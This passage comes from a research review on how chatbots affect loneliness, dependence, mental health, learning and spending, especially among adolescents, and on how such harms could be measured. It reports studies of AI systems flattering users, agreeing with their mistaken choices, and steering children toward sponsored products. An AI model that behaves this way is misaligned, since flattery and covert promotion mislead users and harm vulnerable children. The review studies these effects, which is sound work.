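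Flattery from a chatbot may affect how people feel about their friends and families. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Most discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the rest used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm.

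By the end, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends or family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral chatbot group. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their general mood was no different. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned to treat that measure as exploratory. It still suggests how people could come to want a chatbot more without liking it any less, if its constant agreement makes an ordinary friend seem like hard work.

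In a separate experiment, 500 adults tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep using the sycophantic one. This group mostly said that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, not that its advice was better.

### Taking the chatbot away

Researchers can also look for dependence by seeing what happens when people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

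People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave it up for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person. Two weeks after they regained access, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change, and they worked about as much as before.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. Some said they had asked family, friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the chatbot. A person who asks her sister for a recipe may also hear about her sister's week. The results suggest that an assistant can reduce contact with other people even when its users aren't emotionally attached to it.

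The participants do not seem to have been emotionally dependent. Of those who finished the survey after two weeks without AI, 81% had kept to the rules, and on average abstaining hadn't made them less happy. But Zhao and colleagues only admitted people who were willing to stop for $40 a week, so anyone who couldn't do without ChatGPT would presumably have declined. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, and some may have reported a better social life because they expected one. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

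### Why the results differ

| Trial | What people did | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Talked to a companion daily for a week | Control group | Less lonely |
| UBC News | Talked to a chatbot daily for two weeks | Writing a diary | No clear difference in loneliness |
| *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | Talked to a companion daily for 21 days | Word games | No overall difference |
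| Ibrahim and colleagues | Got flattering advice for three weeks | Neutral advice | Less satisfied with social contact |
| Kirk and colleagues | Talked to a friendly chatbot for four weeks | A formal chatbot | More attached, no healthier |
| Fréget and colleagues | Discussed personal topics with AI for 28 days | Life as usual | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for 14 days | Giving it up for one day | Less lonely |

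Some of these results are compatible. A chatbot can ease loneliness for an evening and leave it unchanged after a month. It can also help more than doing nothing on a lonely night, but no more than keeping a diary over two weeks, and less than contact with another student.

The choice of comparison also limits what a trial can find. Kirk and colleagues compared friendly chatbots with formal ones, so they would have missed any effect on health that both kinds had. The OpenAI and MIT trial had the same limitation, since everyone in it used ChatGPT. Fréget and colleagues compared AI conversations with ordinary life and found a difference, but it might have come from the daily self-reflection, the chatbots, or the time both took up.

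The hardest results to reconcile are that people felt relief after a week with a companion chatbot, while people in the French trial grew lonelier over a month. The difference in duration could plausibly explain this, because novelty wears off and effects on friendships take time to build up. The difference in products could too, since one trial used a companion that the researchers had set up to be caring and the other used whatever chatbots people had available. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same chatbot to similar people for a week, a month and a year.

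So far, the evidence that chatbots increase attachment is stronger than the evidence that they cause harm. Friendly chatbots increased several kinds of attachment in a large trial that precisely controlled the chatbot's behaviour. Harm to social life appeared in some trials but not others, and the measured effects were small. These results are mildly reassuring about the average adult over a month, but they don't rule out harm to lonely people over a year.

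### Would adolescents react differently?

Effects may be larger in adolescents, who are still learning how to make friends, settle quarrels and put up with people who disagree with them. A chatbot that replaces some of that practice could harm them more than it would harm an adult. In Kim and colleagues' study, 11- to 15-year-olds felt closer to a chatbot that talked like a friend. In an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas singles out older and younger people in discussing the risks of AI companions.

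Younger adults also use AI for company more. Among the British adults in the four-week trial, the odds of having done so in the past year fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 20-year-old would have nearly twice the odds of a 50-year-old. Extending this trend to 13-year-olds would not show that they are more dependent, because people can use AI for company without depending on it, and a teenager may be trying out companions mainly because her friends are.

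There are also reasons to expect smaller effects. Most teenagers have to see people their own age at school every day, while an adult who works from home can go a week without meeting anyone. Parents can notice a problem and limit an app. Few young users say they enjoy AI a lot, and people who start out lukewarm about it may have little attachment to it. Teenagers' enthusiasms can also be short, although a character that a girl drops after six weeks could still have been important to her during that time.

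The effect may not be concentrated in obviously vulnerable children. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery affected adults with weaker social ties more than others. But the companion De Freitas and colleagues studied helped people who had been lonelier beforehand, and a lonely teenager has more to gain from an attentive listener. The teenagers a companion helps most at first could also be the most likely to need it a year later.

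How long someone has used a chatbot could also matter. When people gave up AI, loneliness fell more among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while minutes of daily use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. Most of these trials only admit people aged 18 or over, and a child who starts using a chatbot at nine will have had nine years to form such routines by then.

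Chatbots may also affect children in a different way from adults. An adult who asks ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet may miss out on a chat with a colleague, but a twelve-year-old who asks a chatbot for help with fractions may spend fewer evenings doing homework with her father, even if she isn't attached to the chatbot. Whether she loses anything depends on what those evenings were like. If they usually ended in tears, she and her father may get on better without them.

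## Are children coming to rely on chatbots?

Some children clearly are coming to rely on chatbots. Teenagers have written online about losing sleep to AI characters, neglecting schoolwork and failing to quit. Surveys also find that children who take their feelings to a chatbot are much more likely to be anxious or depressed. But it's impossible to tell from the posts how common dependence is, or from the surveys whether chatbots made anyone feel worse. The evidence on schoolwork is firmer, because researchers have randomly assigned pupils to study with or without AI. In those experiments, the effect depended largely on whether the chatbot did the pupils' thinking for them.

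### Teenagers who say they can't stop

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI. Users who said they were 13 to 17 years old wrote the posts between January 2023 and April 2025, before the company barred minors from open-ended chat.

The researchers compared the posts with a standard description of behavioural addiction, an addiction to an activity such as gambling. The activity takes over a person's thoughts, changes their mood and conflicts with the rest of their life. They need more of it to get the same effect, feel bad without it, and go back to it after quitting.

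Some posts matched each part of this description. One teenager had stayed in bed, skipped meals and slept badly. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. One skipped classes to chat, and a former straight-A student described losing all motivation. In 60 of the 318 posts, teenagers were frustrated that they couldn't stop, and in 15 they described quitting and then going back.

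A few posts come close to describing full emotional dependence. One teenager felt anxious when away from a character but bad while talking to it, because it was fake. Another had given up drawing and writing fan fiction. These accounts describe something much more serious than the mild attachment that the four-week trials found in adults.

The teenagers most often gave emotional difficulties as their reason for starting. Some had created a character to act as the parent they felt they lacked. Others started because they were bored, enjoyed the storytelling or wanted to talk to a celebrity character. Thirteen posts described use that began innocently and grew. Some teenagers managed to cut down because they recognised the harm, got more involved in life offline or became frustrated with new restrictions on the app.

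In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) later extended the search to 260 Reddit communities and collected 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Posters described finding comfort, practising difficult conversations and exploring their identity, but also becoming dependent and having trouble at school. Knowing that a character was artificial did not stop people from feeling guilty towards it or grieving for it. Reminding a teenager that a character isn't a real person may therefore do little to weaken the attachment.

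### How common is this?

Reddit posts can't show whether children are coming to rely on chatbots. The researchers found the 318 posts by searching for terms such as "obsess", "unhealthy" and words beginning with "addict", so most of the results were bound to describe a problem. Frustrated users wrote 60 of those posts, or 19%, but that figure doesn't measure the share of teenagers on Character.AI who are frustrated. Contented users have little reason to write about their habits, and badly dependent users may be too ashamed to. The counts may also understate these teenagers' problems, since someone who didn't mention losing sleep may still have lost some.

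The writers' ages are uncertain too. For the larger collection, a language model classified each writer as aged 13 to 17 or not, using clues such as mentions of exams or parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts it attributed to teenagers were counted as correct, but nobody could check the writers' real ages.

Records of what children type suggest more ordinary use. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux and colleagues (2026) studied 3,363 American minors whose parents had installed Aura, a monitoring app that recorded what the children typed into AI apps on their phones and tablets. Several of the researchers work for Aura. The typical child used these apps on only four days during the study and sent about six messages to an app on each day of use.

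The researchers counted each day a child used a particular app, and a day could count toward more than one category. Children used the app as a tool on 62% of these days, for sexual role play on 15%, for romantic role play on 8% and for friend-like conversation on 6%. Sexual and romantic role play were relatively more common among younger users.

Some use was far heavier than these averages. At the extreme, one child sent 2,865 messages to a single app in a day. Children typed more on days that involved violence, sexual or romantic role play, or emotional support, so counting days understates how much of children's attention these conversations take up.

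This sample has its own biases. Parents who pay for monitoring may be unusually worried, and their children may have switched off the recording keyboard or used another device for anything they wanted to hide. The study also did not cover laptops, where children do much of their homework. Still, it is better evidence of typical use than a search for posts about addiction, and it suggests that the teenagers who write such posts on Reddit are unusual.

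### Children who confide in chatbots are often struggling

*Affective Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Youth Mental Health*, by Kamilla Bonnesen and colleagues in JAMA Pediatrics, reports the largest survey on this subject, which covered 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) in Ontario, Canada. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, about 21% of the students had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for relationship advice. Of these students, 57.7% had emotional difficulties at a clinical level, compared with 29.2% of the others.

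The students answered questions about symptoms of anxiety and low mood. A score above the threshold for a clinical level is not a diagnosis, but it makes a diagnosable disorder likely, as Horváth (2026) explains in *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben*.

In a group of 100 such students, about 21 would have turned to a chatbot for emotional reasons. Of those 21, 12 would have serious difficulties, as would 23 of the other 79. A teacher who worried only about those 21 would miss about two thirds of the students with serious difficulties.

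Students who confided in chatbots were also lonelier and felt that they mattered less to other people. Clinical-level difficulties were about twice as common among these students as among others, and 26% more common after the researchers adjusted for these feelings, demographic differences and use of AI in schoolwork. If lonely students turn to chatbots, adjusting for loneliness was right, and unmeasured differences might explain the remaining 26%. But if chatbots make students lonely, the adjustment also removed part of the harm chatbots cause.

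Smaller surveys in the United States have similar findings. NPR reports that, in surveys by the JED Foundation and Common Sense Media, most children use chatbots for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious, and that how they use chatbots is related to their mental health. Langreo (2026), in *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health*, also reports a link between certain uses of AI and poorer wellbeing. If most children sometimes use a chatbot when they are stressed, that alone can't be much of a warning sign.

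McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Among 12- to 14-year-olds, about one in ten had. In an earlier survey by the same team, which worded the question slightly differently, the figure was 13.1% across all ages.

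Most of this use was occasional. Of those who had sought such advice, 5.8% did so daily or almost daily, which is about 1 in 90 of all the young people surveyed. That figure is based on perhaps ten respondents, and someone who asks for advice every day isn't necessarily dependent. But it suggests that very frequent use for emotional support is rare, which is useful context for the Reddit posts.

Nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used chatbots for mental health support (Sandle, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*). This is far below the American and Canadian figures. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, since a girl who asks ChatGPT how to make up with a friend may not think of it as mental health support. Use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people.

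The British charity Internet Matters found a similar pattern when it surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, reports that 35% said chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The share was 50% among vulnerable children, who included those with special educational needs and those who needed professional help with a physical or mental health condition. This definition is broad enough to include a dyslexic boy who has plenty of friends but gets extra support at school. A chatbot can also feel like a friend to a child who could easily do without it.

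### Does distress lead to use, or use to distress?

The simplest explanation for these findings is that unhappy children look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot is always available. But chatbots could also make children unhappier, for example by keeping them up at night, agreeing with their gloomiest thoughts or taking time they would have spent with friends.

| What happens | If distress leads to use | If use deepens distress |
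|---|---|---|
| Two children rely on chatbots equally, but one is more anxious | The anxious child relies on them more later | No difference later |
| Two children are equally anxious, but one relies more on chatbots | No difference later | The reliant child is more anxious later |
| A child's distress eases for some other reason | She uses the chatbot less | Her use need not change |
| A child stops using the chatbot | She feels no better, and may miss the support | She feels better |

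Both explanations can be true of the same child. An anxious girl might open a chatbot for relief, then see less of her friends and become more anxious.

A single survey can't tell the explanations apart, so researchers survey the same children at least twice and estimate two equations:

later reliance = a × earlier reliance + b × earlier distress

later distress = c × earlier distress + d × earlier reliance

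A positive b means that distressed children later rely on chatbots more than less distressed children who started with the same level of reliance. A positive d means that reliant children later become more distressed than less reliant children who started with the same level of distress.

In an early study, *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents with an average age of about 13. On their questionnaire, 17% were dependent on AI in the first survey and 24% in the second. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), reports that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence in this study, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Distressed adolescents seemed to become dependent partly because they used AI to escape their problems and for social contact.

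*Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* contrasts this one-way effect with research on internet addiction, where the influence appears to run in both directions. The Chinese result is only partly reassuring. Chatbots have become much better company since then, and a shorter study would miss harm that took two years to develop. An average across thousands of adolescents could also hide a few who got much worse.

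Later studies of somewhat different groups are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use of companions predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people who kept using them had less contact with other people. This is what we would expect if use deepens distress. But more than three in five participants did not complete the second survey, and the study followed Character.AI users in general, not just minors.

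Chatbots could both reduce and increase loneliness in the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, and students with more of this anxiety became lonelier. For example, a student might feel better after practising a difficult phone call with a chatbot, but then keep practising instead of making the call.

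The researchers could not get a stricter model to work that would have separated changes within each student from lasting differences between students. This limits what we can conclude, because a shy student, for example, may always use chatbots more and worry more about meeting people than other students do, without either making the other worse.

Reliance and distress may also have a common cause. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. A boy whose father belittles him may understandably become anxious, and may also like talking to a chatbot because it is never cruel. Taking away the chatbot would not stop the abuse that causes his distress.

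More evidence from adolescents may be coming. UNC's *Psychology researcher talks about teens and generative AI* (2025) reported that Anne Maheux, who also led the keystroke study, was launching a long-term study of how digital risks affect different children. The study doesn't seem to have produced results on chatbots yet. In February 2026, she was still calling for research into whether vulnerable young people seek out AI or whether AI contributes to their problems (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026).

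The evidence that distress leads adolescents to rely on chatbots is currently stronger than the evidence that chatbots cause their distress. Nagata and colleagues think each may contribute to the other, which is plausible, but they note that most of the research surveyed people only once. The adult trials give some reason to take seriously the possibility that chatbots cause distress, since some people became a little lonelier when they used chatbots and a little less lonely when they stopped. None of these studies randomly assigned distressed teenagers to use a chatbot or go without one.

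### Support for children with little other help

In McBain and colleagues' survey, 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found the advice at least somewhat helpful, and 25% found it very helpful. The researchers point out that chatbots tend to flatter, so some users may have rated how pleasant the advice was rather than how good it was. Their answers are still worth taking seriously, because a teenager who feels calmer after typing out her worries has benefited from the conversation, even if the advice was ordinary.

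What a child would have done without the chatbot matters most. McBain and colleagues cite a finding that four in ten American teenagers with a recent episode of major depression received no mental health care. For these teenagers, the alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or lying awake. A chatbot is cheap or free, needs no appointment and answers at any hour. It also spares a child from confessing something embarrassing to an adult. Horváth reports that Tracy Vaillancourt, one of the Canadian researchers, can easily imagine herself at 15 choosing between an anonymous chatbot and a 45-year-old.

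Some of the teenagers on Reddit described benefits that are hard to dismiss. One, who had left school at 15 and seen many therapists, wrote that everything had changed after finding Character.AI. This is one person's account, and the same teenager might well have become dependent later. Still, it would be odd to count the harms these teenagers report but not the benefits.

Many young people seem to use chatbots alongside other help. McBain and colleagues found that those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot too (27.7%, compared with 19.2% overall). Sandle reports that adolescents in England were adding chatbots to conventional sources of help rather than replacing them. This can be useful, for example when a chatbot helps a child work out what to tell a doctor.

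Of those who had sought advice from a chatbot, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult. Privacy is part of the attraction, and insisting that children report every such conversation would probably deter many of them from asking. But this privacy also means that nobody around a girl is likely to notice if the advice is bad or if she starts to need the chatbot more each week.

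Ordinary chatbots can also fail when a child most needs help. In *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges*, one student complained that AI avoids the subject of suicide and doesn't really answer. Another was heartbroken and kept getting cheerful advice about how to be happy. Specialised programs may do better. Horváth mentions a trial of 210 adults in which those who used a chatbot designed for therapy improved more than those on a waiting list, but this is weak evidence of how a general assistant would affect a 14-year-old who confides in it.

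### Better practice, worse exams

Children can also come to rely on chatbots for thinking. To test for this fairly, researchers have to let pupils use a chatbot and then take it away.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes used a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and that gave hints instead of complete answers. The remaining classes had only their books and notes.

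| What students practised with | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Students who practised with the ordinary chatbot scored about 17% lower in the exam than those who used only books and notes. Many of the chatbot users had simply asked it for the answers. They also didn't realise that they had learned less. A pupil like this, or a parent who sees only the finished homework, could easily believe that the chatbot is helping.

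The ordinary chatbot solved only about half the problems, so students who copied from it often copied mistakes. Current chatbots rarely get school mathematics wrong, which removes one source of harm. But a more accurate chatbot is also more tempting to copy from, so the results might be no better today.

Because the exam came straight after the practice, the experiment shows that students learned less from a session with the ordinary chatbot, not that they lost skills they already had. Four sessions are too few to show whether a year of such homework would leave a student well behind, or whether she would stop copying once her exam results came back.

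Learning from texts seems to suffer in a similar way. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 405 students aged 14 and 15 studied passages by taking notes, asking a chatbot about the text, or doing both. Three days later, students understood and remembered a passage better if they had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, than if they had used the chatbot alone. Most of them nevertheless preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, so students can't rely on their own impressions to tell which method works.

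The combined method is encouraging because it suggests that students can learn while using a chatbot as long as they still do some of the work. Teenagers' own opinions are also mixed. The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) surveyed teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States and concluded that AI can both support learning and interfere with it.

Some pupils may have more reason than others to rely on AI. Nagata and colleagues describe a study in which adolescents who had more trouble with planning and self-control were more likely to use AI and found it more useful for schoolwork. A chatbot that breaks an essay into steps could support a disorganised pupil, or it could take away the practice he needs to learn to plan, and a survey taken at a single point in time can't show which is happening.

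### When AI helps pupils learn

The tutoring version of the chatbot tested in Turkey prevented most of the harm but did not raise exam scores. Other trials with minors have found gains, usually when an adult stayed involved.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), researchers at Google and the mathematics platform Eedi tested an AI tutor with 165 students at five British secondary schools. The AI drafted each message, and a human tutor checked it before the student saw it. The tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts with almost no changes. Students taught this way solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students taught by human tutors alone.

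That is a small advantage from a small trial, and the company that made the AI helped to run it. The result is impressive because the AI was compared with one-to-one help from a human tutor, which is among the best support a pupil can get. A tutor read every message, so the trial can't show how the AI would have done without that supervision, and most children use chatbots at home without it.

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a more ordinary chatbot in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. Secondary-school students in Nigeria practised English with Microsoft's Copilot in after-school sessions for six weeks, with teachers' guidance. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations more than that of students who did not attend. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average student would rise from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

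Some of this gain probably came from the teachers and the six weeks of extra after-school English lessons, not the chatbot, because the comparison group got neither. But a school with few teachers may have no other way to give every pupil that much conversation practice.

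## How could the harms be measured?

Researchers tested the pupils in Nigeria to see how much English they had learned. No equally good test shows whether a chatbot has made a fourteen-year-old dependent on it, changed what she likes, or cost her family money. In each case, researchers have to estimate how she would be different if she had never used the chatbot. They need a comparison group and a measure that distinguishes harm from heavy use.

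| Outcome | Quantity to estimate | Usual instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | How much worse off she is after stopping than if she had never started | Questionnaires | Useful heavy use can produce a high score |
| Tastes | Change in her choices, beyond the change in similar children without the chatbot | Repeated choice tasks | Choices in a test may differ from choices at home |
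| Spending | Extra sponsored choices and extra money spent | Shopping experiments and purchase records | Parents often make the final decision |

### Questionnaires about dependence

Most studies measure dependence by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements. Psychologists originally wrote one such list, the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), for people who depend too heavily on another person. Its items concern either submission to the other person or craving for them. Sirvent-Ruiz et al. (2022) tested the scale on 762 people, including a clinical group of 212 who were emotionally dependent.

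*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT, in which researchers reworded questionnaire items about craving another person to refer to a chatbot. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would feel unbearably empty if the chatbot became distant, whether losing access would be more than they could bear, and whether they always needed it to be available. They also completed the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which covers lingering thoughts about the chatbot, failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, abandoned hobbies and lying to family about use.

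The Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight statements, each rated from 1 to 7, so totals run from 8 to 56. People say whether they would feel anxious without chatbots, whether they need to open one before starting work, whether they ask for help with tasks they could easily do alone, and whether life without chatbots would be uncomfortable. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) tried a Spanish version on 200 students in Paraguay, aged 18 to 55, and found an average total of 21.8.

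Many of these statements come from research on addiction. Someone who needs more and more alcohol, feels anxious without it and drinks to feel better probably has a drinking problem. The same answers are much weaker evidence of a problem when the activity is useful. The girl who practises French with a chatbot for two hours a day spends more time on it each month, opens it before her homework, keeps it running in the background and would find life less comfortable without it. If she rated those four statements 6 and the other four 1, she would score 28, well above the average Paraguayan student, even though the chatbot has only helped her.

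The OpenAI and MIT trial gives some reason to think that measures of emotional dependence can also pick up practical reliance. Among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, those assigned to impersonal topics, such as recipes, budgeting and gardening, tended to score higher on emotional dependence. They may have come to rely on the chatbot for everyday decisions. That would be worth knowing, but someone who wants a recipe assistant to be available at all times isn't necessarily attached to it.

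Researchers also disagree about what the scores mean. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* used five items adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) based its 20 items on interviews and theories of problematic internet use. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* used the same eight statements as Barrios and colleagues but treated the total as a degree of reliance rather than a sign of addiction. A review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues), concludes that the field lacks a common framework.

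Most papers report that a scale is internally consistent, meaning that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Consistency is necessary but proves little, since eight questions about enthusiasm for chatbots would also be consistent. A dependence scale should also predict something that matters. In Paraguay, total scores had almost no correlation with anxiety (0.07) or depressive symptoms (0.10), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. School counsellors therefore shouldn't use the scale to find unhappy students, and Barrios and colleagues advise against doing so. The scale may still measure dependence, which is different from distress.

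A simple improvement would be to report answers to the statements about consequences separately. Losing sleep, dropping hobbies and lying to parents are bad signs whatever the chatbot is for. When researchers average these answers with those about frequent use, a child can get a high score from harmless use alone.

### Are any of these scales valid for minors?

The closest candidate is the questionnaire used in *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*. The researchers adapted five craving items for human-AI interaction. Five experts reviewed the wording, and the researchers tried the items out on adolescents. They then gave the questionnaire to pupils at six Chinese schools and analysed answers from 1,589 of them, aged 14.6 on average. Answers to the five items were highly consistent with one another. Scores correlated only weakly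 (0.22) with scores for addiction to short videos, so the scale wasn't just measuring a general weakness for screens.

That is a good start, but the researchers call the support preliminary. They did not test whether the scale could distinguish dependence from frequent use, or whether high scorers were functioning worse. A convincing validation would compare scores with clinicians' interviews, sleep records and schoolwork, and repeat the questionnaire a few weeks later to see whether the answers were stable. It would also check that eleven-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds understand "emotionally dependent" the same way.

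Until the eight-item chatbot scale has a clinical cut-off score, the share of children counted as "dependent" will partly reflect where researchers set the threshold. Huang, Lai and colleagues classed 17% of Chinese adolescents as dependent, but a different threshold would have given a different figure. Comparing average scores between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem because it requires no threshold.

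### Watching what children do

A child may not know that she depends on a chatbot, or may not want to admit it. Her behaviour can be better evidence than her answers, though every behaviour also has harmless explanations.

| What researchers could observe | Possible sign of dependence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A planned week without the chatbot | Distress that lasts, or secret use | Annoyance at losing a useful tool |
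| Sleep and friendships | Less of both than in a comparison group | Exams, or a quarrel at school |
| Work done without the chatbot | Worse results than children who never used it | An unfamiliar type of test |
| Enjoyment and effort to return | More effort for less enjoyment | The novelty has gone, but she needs it for homework |

Planned breaks fit the definition of dependence most closely, because they show what happens when a child stops using the app. Researchers could block the app for a randomly chosen half of a group and ask all the children about their mood each evening. They should also record whether children tried to get round the block and what they did with the free time. For comparison, a third group could give up something else they enjoy, such as a favourite game, since most teenagers would complain about losing that too.

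Breaks in use can also happen without researchers arranging them. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users described it as losing a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, *From Reliance to Overreliance*, 2026). However, a permanent loss is different from a week's pause, and grief alone doesn't show that the app was harmful, because people also grieve for friendships that were good for them.

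Sleep is relatively easy to measure with a wrist tracker or an app's message timestamps, but friendship is harder. The OpenAI and MIT trial used a scale on which people count the friends they have seen or heard from in the past week, with "five to eight" as one possible answer. A girl who used to spend ten hours a week with six friends and now sends each of them one text would still choose that answer. A short diary of whom she saw and for how long would show the change.

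The Turkish mathematics experiment, which tested students without the chatbot, is a good model for measuring cognitive reliance. Researchers can also ask about the habit directly in a questionnaire. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* used a 22-item scale that covers habits such as asking AI for answers without thinking first. But the Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned, so an exam is the safer measure. A second exam months later would show whether the chatbot users had caught up.

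To find out whether children still want to talk to a chatbot after they stop enjoying it, researchers need to measure wanting and enjoyment separately. Children could rate how much they enjoyed each conversation, and researchers could measure wanting by how much effort a child will make to have another, such as solving dull puzzles to unlock it. If effort rises while enjoyment falls, and this happens more often than in a group using a plainer chatbot, the chatbot being tested is probably the cause.

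The timing of all these measures matters. The OpenAI and MIT researchers took their starting scores for dependence after the first week, because people can't rate their need for a chatbot they haven't used. The baseline therefore included any attachment that formed in the first few days. People who began with high scores also tended to score lower by the end, perhaps because extreme scores often drift back towards the average. Researchers who recruited only very attached teenagers and gave them a break from the chatbot would see the same drift, and could wrongly credit the break for it.

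### Measuring a change in taste

A chatbot's effect on taste is best measured by giving children the same kind of choice several times. Before anyone uses the chatbot, each child picks from 20 pairs of games, books or activities. Researchers then randomly decide who gets the chatbot, and everyone chooses again after three months:

Shift in taste = (after − before, with the chatbot) − (after − before, without it)

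Suppose children with the chatbot pick strategy games in 8 of 20 pairs at the start and 12 at the end. Children without it go from 8 to 10, perhaps because a new strategy game has become popular at school. The chatbot's effect is the additional 2 choices in 20, or 10 percentage points. Without the second group, researchers would have estimated the effect at 20 points.

Each child should be told that she will receive one of the things she picks, drawn at random, so that she has a reason to choose what she wants rather than what she thinks will please the researcher. The pairs should also change between rounds, because children remember their answers and may repeat them to seem consistent.

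A choice between two pictures is a weak measure of taste, because a boy may pick the chess set and never open it. Researchers could check some months later whether he has played, and whether he still wants to after losing access to the chatbot. They would also need to keep children who have the chatbot apart from those who don't. If half a class has it and talks about a game at lunch, the other half will hear about the game, and the measured effect will be too small. Assigning whole schools to one group or the other avoids most of this problem but requires many more children.

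Researchers could use the same data to test whether tastes are narrowing, by counting how many different books each child chose and how much the children's lists overlapped. They need both counts because a chatbot could widen each child's reading while making reading across the class more alike.

### Measuring an effect on spending

For spending, the basic measure is how much more often children choose sponsored products when a chatbot promotes them. It is safer to compare the promoting chatbot with a neutral one that shows the same products in the same order than to compare it with chance. When researchers choose the sponsored product at random from five, a child who ignored the promotion would pick it 20% of the time. But adults in the bookshop experiment chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time when a neutral chatbot merely listed them first.

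A rise in sponsored choices shows influence, but showing harm requires further measures. Researchers can ask a week later whether the child would choose the same thing again. Some children would regret a purchase even without a promotion, so only the extra regret in the promotion group counts. Refunds are stronger evidence because they take effort, but they miss most cases. A child may not know that she can ask for one, and her parents may not bother over $3. Parents may also return a good toy because it was too expensive.

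Researchers can also reveal the sponsorship and let the child change her mind. In the bookshop, this cut the share of adults who kept their book by about 5 percentage points. Researchers should probably offer children another product of the same price, instead of the dollar offered to the adults, so that switching reflects doubts about the choice and not a wish for cash. They would learn little from testing six-year-olds this way, since many don't yet understand what a sponsor wants.

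None of this shows whether the family spent more in total, because a girl who buys a sponsored game may skip the one she had planned to buy. Household purchase records would show whether total spending rose. A parent could also keep a diary of what the child asked for and how often, since arguments in a shop are also a harm.

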